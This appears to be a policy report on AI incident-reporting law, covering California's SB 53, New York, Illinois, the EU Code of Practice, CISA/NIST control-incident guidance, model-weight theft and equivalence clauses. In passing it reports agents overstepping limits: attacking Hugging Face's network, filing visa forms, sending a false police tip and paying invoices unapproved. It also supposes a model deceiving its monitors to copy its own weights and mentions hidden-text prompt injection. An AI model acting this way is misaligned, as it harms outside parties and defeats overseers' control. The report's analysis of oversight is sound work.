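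No general reporting duty seems to have applied to either Anthropic incident. The visa forms and the police tip are not known to have exposed anyone's personal data, and the State Department and the police were not victims of a hack in the usual sense. SB 53's deception category did not apply, because a model that misleads the police has not deceived its developer. Anthropic reported the visa forms to the government voluntarily.

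### When the AI system is the source

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, jointly published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies call this kind of event an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. According to National Law Review, the term covers events in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The operator's limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if nobody thought to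 forbid it.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from incidents under federal cybersecurity law, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a control incident may have no target under cybersecurity law. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its payment system and asks it to prepare invoices for approval, and the agent pays one without waiting for approval. The company would have no cybersecurity incident to report, because the agent used a valid password, no outsider broke in and no data leaked. Yet the company has discovered that its agent spends money without permission. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and movements of physical machinery.

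Existing federal guidance has the same limitation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation on NIST's standard guide to responding to cyberattacks, lists several roles AI can play in an incident and identifies "victim or target" as the one that fits the working definition. MeriTalk reports that NIST may split the next version of the guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still do harm. NIST has set no deadline for this work.

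The new definition also has a gap, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If someone hides text on a web page to make an agent send a false police tip, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, so the event is not a control incident. TechRadar calls this a blind spot. The distinction makes sense because outside attacks and unprompted misbehavior need different remedies, but a company may need weeks to establish which one occurred. If legislators made the definition a reporting trigger, the company would have to know the cause of an incident before it knew whether to report it.

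The guidance asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. Developers should then make any legally required reports, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should go beyond which systems the agent entered and focus on what it did without permission and why, information that is missing from a report by a victim such as Hugging Face.

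The guidance is voluntary, so it creates no duty. The White House has separately begun designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the guidance's practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company might then report control incidents to its insurer before any statute requires it to report them to a government.

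### Borrowed channels and their old triggers

Governments often collect reports about AI through an office that already receives other kinds of reports. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own, using data to 30 July 2026. Four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. They found that when a reporting duty uses an older law's channel, it applies to whoever that law already covered, usually businesses that use AI and seldom the companies that build the models.

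When an existing reporting channel is extended to AI incidents, its original trigger still applies. Suppose a country tells banks to report AI incidents through the form they already use for technology failures. That form requires a bank to report interruptions to banking services. The bank would have to report a day-long crash of its AI assistant, but not that the assistant had secretly moved a customer's money between accounts, because service was never interrupted. The developer would have no duty to report, even if it had seen the same behaviour at five other banks. Announcing that the form now covers AI would not change either result unless someone also rewrote the trigger.

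The study is a working paper still open to corrections, but its main finding is plausible because it follows from how older laws work. Assigning reports to an existing agency does not have to cause the same problem. New York's reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, but the legislature gave the department a new reporting trigger copied from California instead of its existing one for banks, so the resulting gaps come from California's definition. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions don't define general-purpose AI, which makes them harder to apply to a model developer.

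### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI proposes to close these gaps by making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, developers and the companies that the agents breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties.

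The argument for reporting near misses is that whether a failure causes harm is often a matter of luck. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's, and a patient had died, SB 53 would have required a report, even though the flaw in OpenAI's test environment would have been the same. A government that received reports only of harmful incidents would learn of the flaw after the patient had died. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. A collection of reports could reveal which safeguards usually stop an agent and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

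Internal testing matters because people used to assume that danger began when a company released a model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which treats AI as a national security matter, covers only incidents after deployment. That limit was more reasonable when a model in testing could do little except produce text. The agents in the 2026 incidents could browse the web, run code and submit forms, and OpenAI had removed some of their restrictions to see what they could do.

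A law could exempt failures that stay inside a test and still require developers to report those that reach outside it. Developers test models in order to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every failure it provoked might look less hard for them. That is a sensible reason to exempt contained failures, but it doesn't apply once an agent sends a message to the police or enters another company's network, because the event then affects people who never agreed to take part. A developer would also usually find it easier to establish whether an agent had left the test than to judge how much the agent had raised the risk of catastrophe.

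The larger worry about near misses is the number of reports. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues, and developers run far more tests than that. If every blocked attempt by an agent to exceed its task counted as a near miss, one company could produce thousands of reports a year, and officials might overlook the few that mattered. The Cal OES spokesperson's remark about not making every cybersecurity incident reportable may reflect this concern.

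The number of reports would depend largely on what counts as one event. The attack on Hugging Face consisted of thousands of actions by about 700 agents, but one report could have described it. A rule that groups related actions would reduce the number of reports. It would also help with the problem Gomez and colleagues identified, because a series of minor failures could together become reportable. Counted this way, the volume looks manageable. Even Mitiga's tally of more than 80 incidents, if they all occurred between July and October, works out at about 20 a month across four companies. The true number of near misses is surely higher, since the tally includes only events that somebody noticed and recorded.

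Another way to limit the volume of reports is to require them for grave events and make them voluntary for near misses. A supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggests mandatory reporting for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Hugging Face incident fits none of those categories, so this rule would not require anyone to report it, and neither did SB 53.

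An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes that the country's AI Safety Institute keep a national register of near misses, with each existing regulator setting the reporting threshold for its own sector. Specialists would then decide which near misses matter in health care or finance. But an agent that files visa forms belongs to no obvious sector, so the register would leave the same gap unless the institute could also accept reports that no regulator had asked for.

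A less demanding arrangement would separate urgent reports from routine ones. Large developers could attach a list of near misses to the risk summaries they already send Cal OES, and file an immediate report only when an agent had affected someone outside the company. Officials would receive a few documents per developer each quarter, and could ask for more detail about anything that worried them.

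So far, there is more evidence of under-reporting than of over-reporting. ENISA received few reports of cyber incidents for 2024. In California, Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Under-reporting would be worse under a duty to report near misses, so safe harbours might do more than penalties to encourage reporting.

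### Attempts to change SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means the definition would include some near misses. It would have covered OpenAI's own recent incident, the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa forms or the police tip, since neither model needed to get past anyone's security or expose a secret. It would also exclude an agent that faked its logs without touching an outside system.

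The request came ten days before the legislature finished its session. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two new laws on AI oversight, AB 1405 and SB 813, which deal with auditors and independent verification organisations. Its list of new laws is not comprehensive, but none of the laws listed changes which events developers must report.

Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations he published on 18 November include more incident reporting and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). These are proposals for legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), so SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears unchanged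 as of December 2026. New York and Illinois will therefore begin enforcing the same definition in January, six months after the attack on Hugging Face showed how little it covers.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being right, but SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of large developers, which might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before its agents did.

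A wider definition of the event would still leave open who has to report it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers that train models above a computing threshold. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on how much freedom they have, which tools they use and where they are deployed. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone who downloaded a model and released such a worm would presumably not report it. The model's developer might never find out, because it cannot observe what people do with a copy on their own computers. The companies with infected machines could report only a cyberattack from an unknown source. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone who supplies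 or deploys an agent, not only the company that trained the model.

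## Stolen model weights as a test case

A developer cannot switch off a stolen model as it can a misbehaving agent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that surveyed AI companies in late 2025, that it can roll back a deployed model worldwide and restrict the tools the model uses. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on malicious users they have caught. These measures work because the model runs on computers the developer controls. A thief runs the copy on their own machines, so the developer can't see what the thief does with it and has no account to ban.

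A stolen copy also loses its safeguards. Filters that screen prompts and answers are usually separate programs, not part of the weights. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training. The developer cannot recall a copy once it circulates. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, but within two weeks someone had posted the weights on an online forum, and they spread by file sharing.

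A government therefore has good reason to learn of a theft before anyone is hurt. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter article from July 2026, warns that Chinese companies' tendency to release their models' weights could spread dangerous capabilities to "non-state actors". Publishing stolen weights would have the same effect, though a thief working for a foreign state could use them in secret. Officials who hear of the theft early can warn other developers about the intruder and tell hospitals and power companies what kind of attack to prepare for.

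Transformer also reports that senior American officials describe distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as "stealing". Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities, but the weights never leave the developer's servers, so the provisions on weight theft don't cover it.

### How the AI laws treat weight theft

| Law | When weight theft is reportable | Clock |
|---|---|---|
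| California, SB 53 | If death or bodily injury results | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, bill signed in December 2025 | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours from learning of it or having a reasonable belief |
| New York, final text of March 2026 | If death or bodily injury results | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | If death or bodily injury results | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
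| EU Code of Practice | As a serious cybersecurity breach, with no injury needed | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement |

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the condition "that results in death or bodily injury" applies to all unauthorised access to model weights, as well as to altering or copying them. Summaries of the state laws can omit this condition. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable in Illinois without mentioning it, although the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill includes it. A compliance officer who relied on that summary would wrongly conclude that developers must report thefts of weights even when no death or injury results.

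SB 53's reporting duty is stricter when a model copies its own weights than when a person steals them. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring system and copies its weights to an outside server, the deception may be reportable even if no one is hurt, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would not have to report a spy copying the same weights to the same server until someone was hurt. A lawyer might argue that the spy's theft is itself a catastrophe, because the Act counts intangible property and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion. That argument probably fails because the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to carry out one of the listed acts, which it does not do when a spy steals its weights.

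The Act does require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, and METR notes that they can face fines for not following it. So a theft made possible by skipping a promised safeguard could involve a violation that the company doesn't have to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A duty to report thefts would give the Attorney General better evidence to act on.

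New York's original trigger was broader. In its 2025 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), reportable events included the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or "escape" of model weights. Nobody had to be injured, but the event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or autonomous crimes. The theft of a mediocre model might therefore not have been reportable, though the theft of one that could help someone make a biological weapon probably would have been.

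This clause was dropped after Governor Hochul signed the bill. On 2 January 2026, two weeks after the signing, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described the changes she had agreed with legislators and still listed weight theft as reportable. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, and that the compromise replaced much of it. The final text on the New York State Senate's site kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's injury condition.

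The desire to match California seems to explain the change better than any objection to reporting thefts. Hochul had complained that the bill was not specific enough, but "theft of the model weights" is fairly specific. The vague part was the test of increased risk, and legislators could have clarified it without requiring an injury. The Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements, so it might try to restore theft reporting by rule. A developer could object, however, that the legislature had already replaced the broader definition.

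The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a reporting duty triggered by theft. It defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The five-day reporting deadline applies where a model's involvement "led to" the breach, which is a little awkward as a description of a theft in which the model is simply copied. But the reference to unauthorised actors would make little sense if the deadline did not cover ordinary theft.

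The AI Act itself is a bigger obstacle, because its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could argue that a theft is not a serious incident unless losing the weights counts as serious harm to property. Companies that signed the Code would probably report anyway, because they promised to. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and says Meta declined to sign. If thieves stole model weights from both Google and Meta, Google would have five days to report the theft, but Meta could dispute whether it had to report at all.

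### Whether older laws would require a report

State breach-notification laws would not apply to a theft of weights alone, because weights contain none of the types of information those laws protect. Whether the GDPR would apply is less certain, because the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone can extract real people's details from the stolen model, its theft might be a personal data breach, though the developer would not have to report it if it is unlikely to put those people at risk.

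Securities law is more likely to require disclosure. If a company's business depends on one leading model, the theft of that model could easily matter to investors. The directors could still argue that the theft was immaterial, since the company keeps its own copy, its service continues and the thief can hardly sell the model openly. That argument is stronger if the company is about to replace the stolen model.

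NIS2 would suit weight theft well, because it covers incidents *capable* of causing severe financial loss. But it would apply only if the developer provides a listed service, such as cloud computing.

Weights also fit the usual definition of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The 2025 New York bill repeated this definition. American law lets the owner sue a thief and prosecutors charge him, but it does not require the owner to report the theft. It may discourage a detailed report, because a thief could use an account of failed safeguards to argue that the owner's efforts were not reasonable.

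Export controls restrict what companies send abroad. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. In any case, when a foreign hacker steals a company's weights, the company has not ordinarily exported them. Companies that break export rules can voluntarily disclose the violation in the hope of leniency, but that is not a duty to report a theft.

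### A theft hour by hour

Suppose a developer in California trains a model that exceeds all the computing thresholds and earns billions of dollars a year. Its shares trade in New York, its main European office is in Dublin, and it has signed the Code of Practice. European customers use its models only through a browser or a remote connection, so the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply. The company is not a cloud provider under NIS2 and does no classified defence work. The CIRCIA rule is not yet in force.

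| Hour | What happens | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday 3 May 2027, 9 a.m.) | A monitoring tool flags a huge encrypted transfer from the server that stores the newest model | None |
| 6 (Monday, 3 p.m.) | Engineers find that an outsider has used an employee's password, and suspect that he copied the weights | The Code's five days may start |
| 30 (Tuesday, 3 p.m.) | They confirm that he took a complete copy of the weights and nothing else | The Code's five days start, if they have not already |
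| 78 (Thursday, 3 p.m.) | The directors decide that the theft is material to investors | The four business days for Form 8-K start |
| 150 (Sunday 9 May, 3 p.m.) | | Report to the EU's AI Office due, counting from Tuesday |
| Wednesday 12 May | | Form 8-K due |

If the engineers' suspicion on Monday afternoon already counts as awareness, the AI Office report is due on Saturday instead. The deadlines are otherwise fairly clear. The two reports serve different purposes, because the AI Office needs to know how the theft happened and what the model can do, while investors need to know what the theft may cost.

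The gap is in American law. Although the stolen model and the server it was taken from are both American, the only official body the developer must specifically notify is in Brussels. California, New York and Illinois require no report because nobody has been hurt, and none of the laws discussed so far requires the developer to tell the FBI, CISA or any other security agency. Most companies would presumably call the FBI anyway, but one that feared publicity could wait until 12 May, when officials would read about the theft at the same time as everyone else. A privately owned company would not have to file the Form 8-K, and if it also hadn't signed the Code, it could argue that it had no duty to tell anyone.

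Some of its customers might hear sooner. National Law Review advises businesses to negotiate for notice of incidents from the developers of the frontier models they use, ideally within 72 hours. But a contract that borrowed the final New York definition would have the same gap as the Act.

### Changing one fact at a time

**Personal data.** If the engineers confirmed on Tuesday at 3 p.m. that the intruder had also copied the chat logs of 2,000 European users, the developer would have to notify the Irish data protection authority by Friday at 3 p.m., two days before its report to the AI Office was due. It might also have to warn the users. If the logs contained Americans' Social Security numbers, state breach laws would require more notices.

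The Irish report would concern the logs, and the GDPR would not require the developer to mention the weights, so the two reports would overlap only in how the intruder got in. The logs could embarrass 2,000 people or expose them to fraud, which is a good reason to report the loss of the logs quickly. But the stolen model could endanger many more people, and the deadline for reporting its loss is later in Europe, while the American AI laws set no deadline.

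Suppose no personal data is taken, but a criminal gang obtains the stolen weights, removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's network. The attack delays a patient's treatment, and the delay injures her. At noon on Thursday 27 May, police tell the developer that the gang was running its model. The theft is now a critical safety incident in all three states. The developer must report it to New York's Department of Financial Services and two Illinois agencies by noon on Sunday 30 May, and to Cal OES by 11 June.

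The developer previously owed American AI regulators no reports and now owes four, all with nearly the same contents. The duties in New York's Act apply in addition to those under other laws, so filing reports elsewhere would not excuse the developer from filing one in New York. In Europe, the AI Office already has the original report, so the developer could probably describe the injury in its next update, due by 6 June.

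Without the police tip, the developer might never have learned that its model was involved. Even with the tip, its lawyers could argue that the injury resulted from the gang's attack, not from the theft, especially if the copy had been passed on several times. The state Acts don't explain how direct the connection must be. The Code is broader because it covers harm that a model's involvement led to "directly or indirectly".

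The states' 24-hour rule doesn't help much either because, read literally, it could not require a warning before the first injury. If police had warned the developer on 20 May that the gang was planning the attack, the developer would have known about an imminent danger to life. But the rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses such a danger, and the theft would not become a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt.

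**A foreign state.** Now suppose nobody is hurt, but the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service. A government would probably find this the most alarming version of the theft, but it requires no additional report because none of the duties in this example depends on who the thief is. The suspicion may, however, delay the Form 8-K, because the Justice Department can postpone public disclosure on national security grounds. A company has to contact the FBI to request a delay, which gives listed companies a practical reason to alert American investigators. Private companies lack this reason because they don't need the delay.

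If the thief were foreign, the developer's duties could also conflict. Any delay would apply only to the Form 8-K, so the report to the AI Office would still be due on 9 May. American investigators might want as few people as possible to know about the theft while they watched the intruder, and the report would inform officials in another jurisdiction. The developer could usually still comply with both American and EU law, but it might not be able to if American agencies had given it classified facts about the attacker. The Code lets developers redact their reports to comply with other EU law but doesn't mention American secrecy law. A sensible official in Brussels would accept a report without the classified facts, but the Code should explicitly allow this.

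The Code's security standard also makes it hard to judge whether the developer is at fault for the theft. According to METR, signatories must at least defend their models against insiders and non-state attackers. The Code describes the non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service can afford much more, so its success would not prove that the developer had neglected its duties. A theft report is still useful, because the government needs to know about the threat even if the company did nothing wrong.

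### A duty triggered by the theft itself

The simplest way to close the gap is to require a report when someone steals the weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A report is also most useful at that point. According to act legal, the European Commission believes that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten. If officials learn of the theft within days, they can ask cloud companies and network operators to preserve records that might show where the copy went. Some of those records may be gone by the time the hospital's patient is injured, more than three weeks after the theft.

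Establishing that a file has left a server is also easier than judging whether an event shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Versions of a duty to report weight theft already appear in a bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, in the Code, and in a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act.

Voluntary sharing is a weaker alternative. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information on threats such as unauthorised access to their models. This could warn other developers quickly, but it does not commit the companies to telling a government, and the institute found the details of its implementation unclear. In late 2025, the institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it examined, though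 the companies may have had unpublished internal procedures.

A thief gains little from stealing a model's weights if anyone can download a model nearly as good. Freely available models are improving, and Transformer described Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, as still behind the American frontier but possibly catching up. This is a good reason to limit the reporting duty to frontier models and to exclude weights the developer has already published. It doesn't justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report, because a thief will usually want the models that are still ahead.

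False alarms are a more practical worry. Developers move weights between data centres all the time to make backups or serve customers in another region, and an unusual transfer may be a routine job that an engineer forgot to log. If developers had to report every suspicious transfer, officials might stop paying attention. A duty to report all unauthorised access would be worse, because it could cover an employee who opened the wrong folder. New York's 2025 bill filtered out minor events with its test of increased risk, but that test would have required the difficult judgement that a theft-based trigger is meant to avoid.

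A better filter is a reasonable belief that someone has copied the weights without permission. In the example, that would exclude the alert at hour 0 but include the engineers' confirmation at hour 30, and probably their suspicion at hour 6. All three state laws already let developers amend a report, so a company that later found an innocent explanation could correct its report. It would also help if the law said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which act legal says the Commission accepts for serious incidents. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often developers investigate suspected thefts. But the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, and even if each raised one false alarm a month, that would be 60 reports a year.

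The other objection is that the reports themselves would help attackers, because a collection of them would show how intruders had entered each laboratory and which defences had failed. The state laws exempt the reports from public records requests, but that would not stop a hacker from stealing them. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to restrict certain documents to staff with a specific need to see them, but that rule covers reports related to a company's internal use of its models and might not cover a report about an outside thief.

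This objection is more a reason to keep reports short and limit who receives them than a reason not to report. The first report needs to state which model the thief took, when, whether the copy is complete, and whether the thief may still be inside the network. Officials can inspect the technical evidence at the company instead of keeping it in their own files. SB 53's short, plain statement is too brief for learning from most incidents, but it is about right for stolen weights. Sending the same report to four state offices would create four places from which someone could steal it, so duplicate reporting is a security problem here as well as a nuisance.

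If a 72-hour deadline ran from a reasonable belief, the developer in the example would have to report by Friday 7 May. That is 20 days before it learned about the injured patient, and early enough for officials to warn hospitals that an unknown party had a capable model without safeguards.

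## Letting one report satisfy another law

An equivalence clause lets a report made under one law satisfy another. When the hospital patient in the last example was hurt, the developer owed nearly identical reports to four American offices, and a good equivalence clause could have reduced these to one. But such a clause can only remove duties, so it could not have helped in the three weeks after the theft, when no American law required a prompt report of the stolen weights.

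A clause that lets one report satisfy another law must establish who decides whether the two reporting duties are equivalent. The legislature can decide in the statute, an agency can decide later, or the company can judge for itself and risk being wrong. The clause should also state the test for equivalence, any steps the company must take to rely on the clause, and what happens if the company relies on it and then fails to file the other report.

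### California and New York

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident-reporting requirements. Under the clause, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, but they don't have to require a report to California. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

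A developer that wants to follow the designated federal rule declares its intent to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with SB 53's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it doesn't meet that standard, it has violated SB 53, and a large developer could face the Act's penalties. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal rule no longer passes the tests.

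Because the clause covers guidance documents, it could make a voluntary standard binding. If Cal OES designated the October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents and a developer opted in, California's Attorney General could sue the developer for not following it. Cal OES would first have to decide whether a voluntary request can be "substantially equivalent" to a duty.

New York's RAISE Act sets the same two tests and also requires revocation when a federal rule stops meeting them, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) makes the decision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that developers using the federal route must send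 New York copies of their federal filings. This is the main difference from SB 53, which has no such requirement. Cal OES would therefore know that a developer had chosen the federal rule but might never hear about that developer's incidents. Those incidents would also be missing from the Cal OES annual summary, which covers only incidents the agency has reviewed.

As of December 2026, neither office appears to have designated a federal rule. New York's Act is not yet in force, and there is no binding federal duty to report critical safety incidents that either state could designate.

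Both clauses accept only federal rules, so they don't remove the clearest duplicates among the AI laws. A developer that reports a deceptive model to DFS within 72 hours must still report it to Cal OES, even though New York's report, according to Morrison Foerster, requires the same four items that SB 53 requires in California's.

### The AI Act's partial exemption

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act narrows the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems where other rules apply, but does not remove it. Paragraph 9 covers the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting obligations on the provider, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Paragraph 10 sets the same limit for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them.

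If diagnostic software misses tumours in several patients and one of them dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules and doesn't report it again under the AI Act. If it then finds that the software works much worse for one ethnic group, in breach of EU rules against discrimination, it must report that under Article 73. Medical device regulators mainly look for harm to health and might not notice discrimination, so it makes sense to keep this part of the duty.

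Legislators decided in paragraph 10 of Article 73 that the medical device rules are good enough. But paragraph 9 names no official to determine whether another law's obligations are "equivalent", so the provider must judge for itself, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree. Article 73 doesn't require the provider to declare that it is relying on either paragraph.

Paragraph 10 also leaves a small gap. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but the medical device rules cover harm to health. If an AI-controlled laboratory machine destroyed a valuable archive of old samples without affecting any patient, the manufacturer would probably not have to report it under either law.

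These paragraphs will matter little until the delayed high-risk rules apply. Article 55, the duty for general-purpose models, has no equivalence clause.

### DORA in place of NIS2

NIS2 covers banks, but they report technology failures under DORA instead. Under Article 4 of NIS2, a sector law applies instead if its duty to notify significant incidents is at least equivalent in effect and it gives NIS2's authorities immediate access to the notifications. DORA states that it is such a law for financial firms, so a bank doesn't have to apply for an exemption or prove equivalence.

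For financial firms, DORA replaces NIS2's enforcement rules as well as its reporting duty. If a bank reports late, its financial supervisor handles the breach under DORA, and NIS2's fines don't apply. The supervisor must pass details of the incident to the NIS2 authorities "in a timely manner", which is a weaker requirement than immediate access. A member state can avoid the delay by requiring financial firms to send their reports to the national CSIRT as well, but they would then be reporting to two places again.

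The exemption covers the financial firm but not its suppliers. If a cloud company's failure brings down a bank's payment system, the bank reports under DORA, and the cloud company may still have to report under NIS2.

### CIRCIA's long rulemaking

CIRCIA contains the most detailed of these clauses, but no company has been able to use it yet. Congress passed the law in March 2022 and left much of the detail to CISA, giving the agency 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

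Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA set a new target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments and its intention to streamline the requirements. It planned public meetings for March and April but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part when the meetings were held in June. CISA then aimed for September, missed that date too, and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October.

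The White House review of the CIRCIA rule could last until 30 December, since such reviews can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The rule was still under review in mid-November, and National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. CIRCIA's duties start only on dates set in the final rule, so they almost certainly bind no company in December 2026.

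The rule would probably cover the large AI developers. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. An organisation is covered if it belongs to one of 16 critical sectors and either exceeds the government's size limit for a small business or meets a test specific to its sector. CISA says in the official text of the proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), that the overwhelming majority of organisations belong to at least one sector, and lists law firms, advertising firms and think tanks among those that generally don't. Information technology is one of the sectors, so a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it belongs to none of them.

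Being small would not necessarily exempt a start-up. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) covers technology companies of any size that knowingly supply the federal government. It also covers companies whose software has privileged access to computing resources, which might include an AI coding agent installed on a customer's machine. Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* quotes a trade association's complaint that the rule could cover companies "that do not actually constitute critical infrastructure". According to Fein and colleagues, many participants in the June meetings asked CISA to drop the size test, but the agency made no commitment.

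For developers, the new duty would matter more than the equivalence clause. Under the proposal, a "substantial cyber incident" includes one that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, even if nobody is injured, so stolen model weights should qualify. In the theft described earlier, the developer would have to tell CISA, an American security agency, by Friday 7 May, 72 hours after its engineers confirmed the copying. That deadline is five days before investors learned of the theft.

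The rule would do less about rogue agents, because the duty falls on the organisation that *experiences* the incident. After an attack like the one in July 2026, Hugging Face might have to report, but OpenAI would have a good argument that it did not have to.

### When CIRCIA accepts another agency's report

CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it reports to another federal agency under an approved arrangement. CISA reads the statute as setting five conditions:

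- a law, regulation or contract obliges the company to make the other report;
- that report contains substantially similar information;
- the company must file it early enough for CISA to receive it by CIRCIA's own deadline;
- CISA has a formal agreement with the other agency;
- the two agencies have a working mechanism for passing the report on.

CISA would judge similarity by whether the information is "functionally equivalent", meaning that it serves the same use, gives the same insights and allows the same analysis, even if the two forms look different. A short notice that someone had stolen data would not be enough, because CIRCIA requires much more, including the vulnerabilities exploited, the defences in place, the methods used and any information that identifies the attacker.

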